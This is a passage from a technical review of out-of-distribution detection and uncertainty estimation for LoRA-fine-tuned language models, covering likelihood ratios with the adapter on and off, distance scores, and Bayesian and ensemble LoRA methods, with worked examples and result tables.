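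The researchers, who include the first author of *LoRA-BAM*, also built their own detector, a linear classifier on the activations of one layer. They train it on labelled examples from inside and outside the service and choose the layer where it does best. On the banking questions it reached an AUROC of 0.958 and would reject 18% of valid requests at the same recall. A simpler version also used the labels and a choice of layer, but measured only the direction between the two groups' averages, and it reached 0.70. So choosing a better layer is not enough on these data. The gain came from fitting a full linear boundary to examples of what the service should refuse. A hospital could do this for law questions if it collected some, but not for kinds of question that nobody had thought of.

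Li and colleagues also set the threshold using a method that would work with any of the distances above. They score M familiar inputs held out from training and set the threshold so that a chosen share ε of them would exceed it. The chance of rejecting a future familiar input is then at most ε + 1/(M + 1), or 6% for ε = 5% and M = 99. The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs. If a hospital calibrated its detector on exam questions, the guarantee would not cover the same questions worded by patients.

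## Comparing the model with its adapter on and off

A language model assigns a probability to any text it reads, and a developer can use that probability as an OOD score without measuring distances. The probability alone is a poor score because it depends mostly on how common the wording is. A better score is how much the probability rises when the developer switches the adapter on, which should be a lot for text that resembles the fine-tuning data and little for other text.

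### Perplexity

A model reads text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole text x. The result is usually tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Longer texts have lower likelihoods, since each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the N tokens:

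$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x)\Big)$$

If a text's three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, its likelihood is their product, 0.01, and its perplexity is about 4.6. A detector can flag texts with high perplexity. In the tests by Salimbeni and colleagues, perplexity did worse than guessing on anatomy and was the weakest of the detection scores on law.

To see why, split the log-likelihood under the fine-tuned model into two parts:

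$$\log p_{\text{on}}(x)=\log p_{\text{off}}(x)+\big[\log p_{\text{on}}(x)-\log p_{\text{off}}(x)\big]$$

"On" and "off" refer to the adapter. The first part is the log-likelihood under the original model. It is high for plain English and low for text full of rare terms, whatever the developer fine-tuned the model to do. Only the part in brackets reflects the fine-tuning, and the first part can easily outweigh it.

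This example uses two invented sentences of ten tokens each, one about nerve injuries after a fracture of the upper arm and the other about calling someone back after lunch.

| Sentence | Log-likelihood, adapter off | Log-likelihood, adapter on | Perplexity, adapter on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −60 | −40 | 55 | 20 |
| Everyday | −32 | −30 | 20 | 2 |

Fine-tuning has made the medical sentence far more probable, but the sentence still contains rare words, so its perplexity is higher than that of the everyday sentence. A detector based on perplexity would therefore flag the medical sentence first, while one based on the gain would flag the everyday sentence first.

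### The likelihood ratio

The gain is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

$$R(x)=\log p_{\text{on}}(x)-\log p_{\text{off}}(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{on}}(x)}{p_{\text{off}}(x)}$$

Ouyang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive this score from Bayes' rule. The operator wants the probability that a text is in-distribution (ID), given the text itself:

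$$p(\mathrm{ID}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{ID})\,p(\mathrm{ID})}{p(x)}$$

The adapted model estimates p(x | ID), since its training made in-distribution text more probable. The original model estimates p(x), since it was trained on a broad sample of text. The remaining term, p(ID), is the same for every input, so the ratio p(x | ID) / p(x) is enough to rank them.

The estimates are too rough for the result to serve as a probability. A gain of 20 in natural logarithms means the text is about 485 million times as likely with the adapter on. Since p(ID | x) cannot exceed one, p(ID) would have to be below about two in a billion, which is far too low for a medical assistant that mostly receives medical questions. So the operator still has to set a threshold on held-out data, as with the distance scores.

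Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma instead. This is a theorem in statistics which implies that, if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs were both known, no test could beat the ratio between them. The distribution of unfamiliar inputs is not known, so a detector needs a stand-in. On this view, a detector that uses plain likelihood has a stand-in too, a uniform distribution in which every string of characters is equally probable. Hardly any such strings are readable. The original model is a more realistic stand-in, because most unfamiliar inputs will at least be ordinary language. (Zhang and colleagues put the original model on top of the fraction, so in their paper a high score means OOD.)

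Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance for much the same reason. The likelihood ratio needs no background dataset, however, because the original model has already learned from one.

### One set of weights, two passes

If the developer fine-tuned every weight, computing the ratio requires two complete models. At two bytes per weight, a second copy of Llama2-7B takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. With an unmerged LoRA adapter, the operator needs only one copy and can run the text through it once with the adapter on and once with it off. The medical model's adapter takes about 17 megabytes.

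The extra computation is also modest. The model already has to read the question with the adapter on to answer it, and that pass can supply the first log-likelihood, so only the pass with the adapter off is additional. This second pass processes all the question's tokens in parallel, whereas a model writes its answer one token at a time, so the relative increase in computation is smallest for models that give long answers. The increase is largest for a model that replies with a single letter, where the second pass roughly doubles the computation.

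The two passes cannot share results beyond the first adapted layer, because the adapter changes the input to every later layer. If the developer has merged the adapter, the operator must undo the merge or keep a copy of the original weights.

### A trained prefix instead of LoRA

Ouyang and colleagues tested the ratio with another kind of small add-on, a trained prefix. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced the method, in which the developer freezes the model and trains a set of vectors that the model processes as if they came before the text. Leaving the vectors out switches the add-on off. One batch can mix inputs with different prefixes, so an operator could process a question with and without the prefix in the same batch.

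They used GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and trained about 10 million additional weights to make the training sentences more probable. This training needs no class labels. They compared the ratio with the perplexity of a GPT-2 model with every weight fine-tuned.

The first test used assistant requests from CLINC150, with the unsupported ones as the OOD inputs. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.928. The second test used film reviews from IMDB, with Yelp business reviews as the OOD inputs. The AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.993. At the threshold that accepts 95% of film reviews, the share of business reviews wrongly accepted fell from 42% to 3%.

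On CLINC150, perplexity computed with the prefix attached wrongly accepted 38% of unsupported requests, while the ratio, computed with a prefix on the same model, accepted 28%. Full fine-tuning accepted 32%, so the prefix alone did worse than full fine-tuning, and most of the ratio's benefit on this dataset comes from comparing the passes with and without the prefix.

Many of the requests the ratio missed began like supported ones. "Can you" opens 6.1% of supported requests and 6.6% of unsupported ones. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it scores these words before it reaches the part that makes the request unusual, and the prefix raises their probability in both cases. Ouyang and colleagues left this problem for later work.

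The medical model would probably have a similar problem. Its training questions all have four options, and many exam questions open with stock phrases. The adapter would produce a gain on those parts of a law question in the same format, even if it produced none on the legal content. An operator could sum the gain over only the body of the question, but would then lose some evidence about inputs with an unfamiliar format.

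### Tests on Llama 2 and Mistral

Zhang and colleagues applied the ratio to the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and to Mistral 7B. They trained rank-16 LoRA modules on the query and value matrices, the set-up Salimbeni and colleagues describe, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives AUROCs for the smaller Llama 2. For the last four rows, they trained the model only on legitimate messages.

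| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Plain likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | Unsupported requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Assistant requests (CLINC150) | Unsupported requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
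| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| LingSpam emails | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| SpamAssassin emails | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The figure of 0.008 is weaker evidence against perplexity than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole text, and newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review sentences. Suppose a 200-token post has an average log-probability of −2 per token and a 15-token review has an average of −4. The post has the lower perplexity, but its total log-probability is −400, against −60 for the review, so plain likelihood makes the post look far less familiar.

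Length may also explain part of the perfect score for the ratio. If the adapter added 0.3 to the log-probability of every token in both texts, the post would gain 60 and the review 4.5. The ratio would separate them even though the adapter had learned nothing specific to newsgroups. The IMDB test is fairer because those reviews are long too, and the ratio still scored 1.000. In the three tests on assistant requests, both sides are short utterances, so the improvements are also less likely to come from length. Dividing the gain by the number of tokens would check for this effect, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

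Zhang and colleagues present the ratio as a method that improves with scale. Jin and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 in 2022 and found it worse than their own method. Zhang and colleagues then beat that method with Llama 2. But on CLINC150 the larger Llama 2 scored 0.915, slightly less than the smaller one, and Ouyang and colleagues had already reached 0.928 with GPT-2 and a prefix. The two papers may have split the data differently, so this does not show that GPT-2 is better, but it casts doubt on whether scale explains much of the result. Barkley and colleagues also came close to these results with plain Mahalanobis distance on a frozen model.

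Plain likelihood most clearly outperforms comparing the two models on text messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which spammers use to evade filters. Both models assign such text low probability, so the original model approximates its distribution poorly, and the uniform distribution implicit in plain likelihood approximates it better. Message length could also contribute, as it did for one of the detectors Saghir tested on spam.

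If the operator has examples of what the detector should catch, a second adapter trained on them can replace the original model in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues did this with spam, and the AUROC on text messages rose from 0.866 to 1.000. Ouyang and colleagues trained a second prefix on 250 unsupported requests from CLINC150, which raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.954. Adding a separate prefix for each kind of supported request brought it to 0.967, slightly below the 0.974 from Mahalanobis distance on a BERT model fine-tuned with the class labels. A second adapter is less general than the original method, because examples of spam provide little information about other kinds of unfamiliar input.

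### Questions, answers or both

A model that answers questions produces two texts that an operator can score. Zhang and colleagues compared four versions of the ratio: on the question alone, on the answer alone (as if no question came before it), on the two together, and on the answer given the question. The version for the two together is simply the sum of the first and the last:

$$R(q,a)=R(q)+R(a\mid q)$$

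They expected the answer to help because a specialised model often gives strange answers outside its field. For example, when MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it wrote that 30 of 50 states have them, calculated that this is 60%, multiplied 60% by 50 to get 30 again, and gave 30 as its answer.

The table shows the AUROC of each version for three specialised models with seven billion weights. The familiar questions come from each model's own field, and the unfamiliar ones come from SQuAD 2.0, a general reading-comprehension dataset.

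| Model | Question | Answer | Both | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| Law chat model | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Medicine chat model | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

The best version differs between models, and three of the four versions rank the inputs backwards for at least one model. The full results of Zhang and colleagues do not support their claim that the answer alone is consistently best and always scores above 0.5. The answer given the question did better in all twelve tests on MetaMath, and the question alone did better in all three on the medicine model. For the larger MetaMath model, the answer alone scored 0.496 in one test. The answer alone is still the least risky of the four, but an operator would need examples of unfamiliar questions to find out whether it is best for a given model.

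These tests are also weaker evidence about LoRA than the earlier ones. MetaMath is a full fine-tune of Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues took the law and medicine models from other researchers and do not make clear how those models were tuned.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures of the question-only version to the questions being short and uninformative. The training objective may also contribute. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning made in-distribution questions more probable, which happens reliably only if the developer trains the model to predict the text of the questions. Many developers train it to predict only the answers, which can make the questions either more or less probable as a side effect.

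The answer would not be much use for the medical model either, since that model replies with one letter. The gain on a letter would mostly show that the adapter had taught the model to reply with letters, which the model also does for law questions. A developer could instead train a separate detector adapter to predict the text of the medical questions, without their answers. This would need no labels, and it is close to what Ouyang and colleagues did with a prefix. But like any OOD detector, it would miss the wrong answer to the nerve question.

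### What fine-tuning does to distance scores

The ratio depends on fine-tuning by design, but researchers have disagreed about whether fine-tuning helps distance scores. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) argue in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that it often does harm, while Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that it mostly helps.

Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of RoBERTa, a model in the same family as BERT, as a classifier. Liu and colleagues used LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights and fine-tuned the smallest with rank-16 LoRA. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance before and after fine-tuning, with LLaMA figures for the 7-billion-weight model.

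| Model | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| RoBERTa | Full film reviews (IMDB) | Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| RoBERTa | Some categories of news | Other categories of news | 0.550 | 0.877 |
| LLaMA | Newsgroup posts | Several other datasets | 0.997 | 0.995 |
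| LLaMA | Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | Several other datasets | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA | Some banking requests | Other banking requests | 0.896 | 0.958 |
| LLaMA | Some travel requests | Other travel requests | 0.895 | 0.980 |

In both papers, fine-tuning helps detect unfamiliar texts when they come from the same source as the familiar ones and differ only in topic. On travel requests, fine-tuning cut the share of unfamiliar requests wrongly accepted from 68% to 5%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On banking requests, the share fell from 57% to 23%.

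Uppaal and colleagues explain both parts of their result by how the model arranges its embeddings. Before fine-tuning, all texts from one source form a single tight cluster. Texts from other sources lie well outside it, but texts on a new topic from the same source lie inside. Fine-tuning splits the cluster into one group per class. This makes new topics easier to detect because they no longer overlap with the familiar ones. However, texts from other sources tend to end up in the space between the groups, closer to the familiar texts than before.

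The papers disagree only about texts from a different source. Fine-tuning clearly hurt RoBERTa on these texts but made almost no difference to LLaMA. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. They trained LLaMA to write the class name as text, which they call generative fine-tuning. The usual alternative, discriminative fine-tuning, replaces the model's output layer with a classifier. They note that earlier work, including *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2023), used discriminative fine-tuning even for models that generate text. When they tried both methods on LLaMA, the distance scores got worse with discriminative fine-tuning and stayed high with generative fine-tuning.

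This is reasonable evidence that the objective matters, but it comes from a single in-distribution dataset, SST-2. The two papers also differ in model size and in the share of weights trained. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, which might by itself protect general features. Neither paper compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same model and objective, so the adapter's contribution is unknown.

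Longer fine-tuning can also weaken detection. When Uppaal and colleagues tested how well newsgroup posts could be distinguished from RTE sentence pairs, the AUROC was 0.955 after one pass through the training data and 0.919 after ten. They recommend stopping early. Training only a classifier on top of the frozen model would leave the embeddings unchanged, but it reached only 61% accuracy on the task after 100 passes, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning within ten.

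If the adapter is unmerged, an operator can use activations from both the original model and the fine-tuned model, because the two passes that give the likelihood ratio also produce both sets. The operator could measure a distance in each set and flag an input if either distance is large. If each detector had a false alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate would be at most 10%. Uppaal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues compared the two sets of features but did not combine them in this way.

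The benefit of fine-tuning for related topics may not carry over to the medical model. In the tests on news, banking and travel, the model learned to sort texts by topic, and the unfamiliar texts were about other topics. The medical model learned to choose among four letters, which don't depend on whether a question is about anatomy or surgery, so its training is unlikely to teach it to separate subjects. This would be consistent with the worse-than-guessing results on anatomy that Salimbeni and colleagues got from the last layer of their fine-tuned model.

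Larger models may also need fine-tuning less. LLaMA with 65 billion weights scored 0.951 on banking requests and 0.959 on travel requests without fine-tuning, close to what the 7-billion-weight model achieved after fine-tuning. Compressing the 7-billion-weight model's weights to 8-bit numbers lowered its AUROC on the film-review sentences from 0.991 to 0.955. This matters to developers who train adapters on compressed models to save memory.

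The newest models in any of these comparisons are Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Barkley and colleagues used newer models, but only frozen ones, and did not compute a ratio. The ratio could be less useful for newer models if their general training included a public dataset such as MedMCQA, because the questions would then be fairly probable even with the adapter off, and the adapter would add less. This would not be a problem with a hospital's private records.

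## Estimating uncertainty from several adapters

The detectors described so far use a single task adapter. Because adapters are small, a developer can also train several on the same data, run a question through each and compare the answers. If they differ, the training data did not determine a single answer, so disagreement can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Unlike distance and likelihood scores for the question, disagreement depends on the answers, so it could catch some wrong answers to ordinary exam questions. However, most tests of these methods measure calibration rather than detection, and the few detection results are mostly poor.

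### Why adapters trained on the same data disagree

Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second is zero in every training example. A rank-1 adapter for this layer has A = (a₁, a₂) and a single number B, which is 1 after training. Each training step changes a₂ in proportion to the second input, so a₂ keeps its random starting value. Two training runs might end with A = (1, 2) and A = (1, −1). Both adapters add 1 to the layer's output for the training input (1, 0), so they fit the data equally well. For the unfamiliar input (1, 1), the first adds 3 and the second adds 0.

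Inputs to a real layer are never this simple, but Zhu and colleagues found that trained A matrices still resemble their random starting values, which suggests that something similar happens in large models.

However, all the adapters share the same frozen weights. If the original model wrongly associates upper-arm fractures with the ulnar nerve, every adapter starts with that error, and training on a few thousand exam questions may not correct it. Ensembles of guard models have a similar weakness because their members agree too much to help.

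### Separating disagreement from doubt

Each adapter m gives a probability p_m(y | x) to every possible answer y. With M adapters, the combined prediction is the average:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The entropy of this average measures total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y\mid x)\log \bar p(y\mid x)$$

Total entropy can be high because every adapter is unsure, or because each is sure of a different answer. To tell these cases apart, subtract the average entropy of the individual adapters. The remainder is the mutual information:

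$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The table works this out for two adapters and two possible answers, with natural logarithms, so the units are nats.

| Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
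| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in the first three rows, so a detector cannot distinguish them by total entropy, but it can by mutual information. Mutual information is named for what the correct answer would reveal about the adapters. In the first row, learning that the first answer is correct would be strong evidence for adapter 1 over adapter 2, while in the second row it would favour neither. Mean entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

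The last row shows the main limitation. If both adapters give the ulnar nerve a probability of 90%, the mutual information is zero and the total entropy is low, so neither score flags the wrong answer.

In the third row, the adapters prefer different answers, as in the first row, but less strongly, and the mutual information is about a twentieth as large. A model's confidence tends to grow with further training, so mutual information can rise without any change in which answers the adapters prefer. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, saw a version of this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. After a few passes through the training data, their adapters became more confident in different answers, even on held-out questions from the same dataset. An operator who retrains the adapters for longer would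 need to set the threshold again.

### Training the adapters separately

The most direct way to get several adapters is to repeat the fine-tuning with different random starting values and a different order of training examples. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, did this with LLaMA-13b. The model takes up 25 gigabytes on disk and loads in about six seconds, so five fully fine-tuned copies would need 125 gigabytes. A rank-8 adapter takes up 30 megabytes and loads in a tenth of a second, so five adapters add 150 megabytes to one copy of the model. This saves storage, but the operator still has to run the model five times per question.

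Wang and colleagues found that averaging five adapters usually made the model both more accurate and better calibrated. Adding more adapters, up to the 20 they tried, helped further, but each one helped less than the one before. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute, uses one trained adapter and randomly switches off parts of its input on each of several passes. It barely improved on a single adapter without dropout.

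They also tested how much of the ensemble's variety comes from the starting values and how much from the order of the examples. On CommonsenseQA, either source of randomness was enough for the ensemble to work, and the order of the examples contributed more. The two-input example above predicts that starting values matter mainly for unfamiliar questions, so this result, measured on familiar ones, does not contradict it.

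Ensembles did not help much when training data were scarce. With 411 training questions on science and technology subjects from MMLU, the ensemble answered 41% of test questions correctly and had an ECE of 40%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 81%. The average of five predictions can be that high only if the adapters mostly choose the same answer, so they must have given the same wrong answer to many questions. The ensemble's negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p for the correct answer, was 4.04, much worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

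Wang and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by applying weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, only to B. They used 10,000 to 100,000 times the usual strength and often lost some accuracy. They also tried stopping training early and penalizing predictions that differ from the original model's. Both methods keep every adapter close to the same starting point, so averaging them could stop helping when either method was applied strongly.

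### Fitting a distribution around one adapter

A developer who has already trained an adapter can estimate which other adapters would have fitted the data about as well. The Laplace approximation does this by measuring how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* applied it to LoRA. The result is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights θ̂:

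$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta,\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big)$$

D is the training data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over those data. The constant λ sets how far the weights could plausibly vary before training. For a single weight with λ = 1 and a curvature of 99, the variance is 1/100 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the data determine the weight quite precisely. If the curvature is zero, the standard deviation is 1, as it was before training. In the earlier example, a₂ has zero curvature, so plausible adapters differ in a₂ as much as they could before training.

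The matrix H is too large to store. For an adapter with 4.48 million weights, it would have about 20 trillion entries. Developers approximate it with products of much smaller matrices for each layer, which reduces the extra storage to about five million numbers. Treating only the last layer as uncertain reduces it further.

The method is post-hoc, meaning that it leaves the original training unchanged, but its results depend on how well that training went. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, ran the published Laplace code on Llama2-7B and got an ECE of 35.7% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report 3.5% for the same method, model and dataset. Rahmati and colleagues suspect that their trained adapter was a poor centre for the Gaussian, and note that the developers of BLoB, a rival method, had similar trouble.

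### Learning the distribution during training

The alternative is to train the distribution directly. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation) keeps B fixed at test time but gives every entry of A a mean and a variance. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{q(A)}\big[\log p(D\mid A,B)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

Here q(A) is the learned distribution and p(A) is the prior, the distribution assumed before training. The first term is higher when adapters drawn from q fit the data better. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from p. If an entry of A has little effect on the fit, the second term pulls its variance towards its value under the prior. After training, the operator draws several versions of A and averages their predictions.

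At rank 8, a layer with 4,096 inputs has 32,768 entries in A, and BLoB stores a variance for each. Later methods make fewer entries random. *C-LoRA* inserts an 8 by 8 matrix E between B and A, so that the adapter adds BEAx. Only the 64 entries of E are random. A small neural network computes their means and variances from Ax, so their distribution depends on the question. With the 64 hidden units that Rahmati and colleagues used, this network has about 8,900 weights, compared with 65,536 in A and B together.

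*Bayesian-LoRA* makes both A and B random. For each, it draws a 9 by 9 matrix from a Gaussian and passes it through an invertible function, which allows the distribution to be non-Gaussian. It then multiplies the result on both sides by learned matrices to match the size of A or B, and adds a little noise. Lin and colleagues checked that ordinary LoRA is a limiting case by removing almost all of the randomness. This gave an ECE of 9.77% on OpenBookQA, close to the 9.80% for LoRA. The full method had an ECE of 5.70%.

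The table shows what several methods cost, according to Lin and colleagues. Time is relative to one pass with one adapter.

| Method | Numbers stored for the adapter | Samples | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 4.5 million | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three separately trained adapters | 13.4 million | 3 | about 3 |
| Laplace, all adapted layers | 9.5 million | not listed | 4.4 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 4.8 million | not listed | 1.9 |
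| BLoB | about 6.7 million | 4 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 million | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 million | 4 | 2.8 |

Lin and colleagues also report that a three-member ensemble has three times the peak training memory of LoRA. A developer can avoid this increase by training the adapters one after another on a single copy of the frozen model.

C-LoRA is not in their comparison. Rahmati and colleagues ran it either with ten samples or with a single pass that uses the means. Bayesian-LoRA also has a mean version, which the developer can merge into the frozen weights so that it adds no delay. But a single pass gives only one prediction, so there is no disagreement between samples to measure.

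### The OpenBookQA shift test

Researchers usually test these methods under distribution shift by first fine-tuning a model on OpenBookQA and measuring its calibration on held-out questions from that dataset. They then use ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easy and a challenging part, as a small shift, and MMLU subjects as a large shift. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the format hardly changes.

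The table shows the ECEs, in percent, that Lin and colleagues report for Llama2-7B. Temperature scaling, included for comparison, divides the model's logits by one constant chosen on validation data and uses no distribution over adapters.

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 9.8 | 15.8 | 22.2 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
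| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace, all layers | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| Laplace, last layer | 5.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 3.8 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

A single adapter is badly overconfident on MMLU. On law, it answers 37% of questions correctly with an average confidence of about 73%. Bayesian-LoRA reduces that confidence to about 54% with nearly the same accuracy. Its probabilities on law still carry almost no information, since their NLL of 1.42 is slightly worse than the 1.39 from giving every option 25%.

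The full Laplace method has the lowest error on OpenBookQA and on both parts of ARC, while Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest on three of the four MMLU groups. Lin and colleagues say this is because post-hoc calibration learns a fixed rescaling, which no longer works well when the questions change a lot. This explanation fits temperature scaling, since a constant chosen to remove a gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy on OpenBookQA cannot adjust to a gap of 35 points on law.

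This explanation fits the Laplace method less well, because the spread of a Gaussian over weights affects some questions more than others. Engineering is also a clear exception, since the full Laplace method (12.8%) and temperature scaling (16.1%) both beat Bayesian-LoRA (20.4%). The two Laplace versions differ more than either explanation would suggest. Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer gives good calibration on OpenBookQA but almost no benefit on ARC-Challenge, where the ECE is 21.3% against 22.2% for plain LoRA. The last-layer version treats the earlier layers' computations as certain, though an unfamiliar question may well change them.

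Small differences in this table may also be unreliable. Temperature scaling cannot change which option has the highest probability, so it should not change accuracy. Yet Lin and colleagues report an engineering accuracy of 41.2% for LoRA and 44.4% for LoRA with temperature scaling. The two rows must come from different training runs or evaluations, and other rows may differ for the same reason.

Rahmati and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama2-7B, with chemistry and physics as the large shifts. With ten samples, C-LoRA's ECE was 4.0% on OpenBookQA, 8.8% on ARC-Challenge, 12.5% on chemistry and 18.2% on physics. A single adapter's ECE was 15.3%, 25.5%, 29.7% and 36.2%, in the same order. BLoB was about as good as C-LoRA, with 12.6% on chemistry and 17.6% on physics.

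The accuracies for these two subjects look like averages over three runs on 100 questions, and ECE is unreliable with so few questions. If 100 answers fell evenly into ten confidence groups, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of around 10%, because the accuracy within a group of ten varies a lot by chance. The test can distinguish an ECE of 30% from one of 12%, but probably can't distinguish C-LoRA from BLoB.

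Newer models start out better calibrated. Lin and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.0% on OpenBookQA for Qwen3-14B with ordinary LoRA, about half the Llama2-7B figure, and their method reduced it to 3.4%. Their table of MMLU shifts covers only Llama2-7B, so it doesn't show how overconfident a recent model would be on law.

### Whether disagreement explains the improvement

If disagreement between adapters signals missing knowledge, averaging several of them should change little on familiar questions and a lot on unfamiliar ones. Results from Rahmati and colleagues allow a rough check, because a model that is overconfident at every confidence level has an average confidence equal to its accuracy plus its ECE. The table gives this estimate, in percent, for one adapter and for their ensemble of separately trained models.

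| | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, one adapter | 97 | 94 | 93 | 71 | 69 |
| Confidence, ensemble | 96 | 91 | 89 | 58 | 54 |
| Reduction | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 15 |

The top probability of the averaged prediction falls below the adapters' average top probability only if the adapters choose different answers. The increasing reduction is therefore good evidence that the adapters disagree more as the shift grows, as the theory predicts. But a single adapter's confidence also falls from 97% to about 70%, so an operator gets much of the warning from one pass.

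The same check gives a different result for C-LoRA. Rahmati and colleagues compared C-LoRA with a version in which E has one learned distribution for all questions. Letting the distribution depend on the question lowered the ECE from 17.6% to 12.5% on chemistry and from 26.0% to 18.2% on physics. But it also lowered confidence nearly everywhere, by about 7 points on OpenBookQA and 9 or 10 on the two MMLU subjects. This looks more like a general reduction in confidence than a response to unfamiliar questions.

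C-LoRA also achieves much of its improvement without several samples. On chemistry, the ECE was 29.7% with ordinary LoRA, 15.4% with a single C-LoRA pass that used the means, and 12.5% with ten samples. Shorter training may account for part of the drop from LoRA to the single pass, because longer training tends to make a model more overconfident. Rahmati and colleagues trained C-LoRA for 1,500 steps on most datasets and the other methods for 5,000.

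The results are also hard to reconcile with the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Rahmati and colleagues say they model only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. But chemistry questions are difficult for this model because its knowledge of chemistry is limited, not because the questions are noisy, so the method should have no particular advantage on them.

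Researchers disagree about where to divide aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Balabanov and Linander give the square root of 123,456,789 as an example of high aleatoric uncertainty, because a model of a given design might fail to compute it however much it trained. Many readers would attribute the failure to the model, since the question has one correct answer. Such an error can raise the mean entropy without raising the mutual information, so an operator who checks only the mutual information could miss it.

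### Disagreement as a detection score

Temperature scaling can improve calibration without improving detection. When there are two possible answers, dividing the scores by a constant greater than 1 moves every confidence towards 50% but doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. If the model is 98% sure of its answer to one question and 90% sure of its answer to another, a constant of 2 changes these to about 88% and 75%. The ECE can fall by half while the AUROC for detecting wrong answers stays the same. Lin and colleagues argue that their calibration gains should help a model decide which questions to skip, but their main comparisons use accuracy, ECE and NLL. Rahmati and colleagues report the same three measures.

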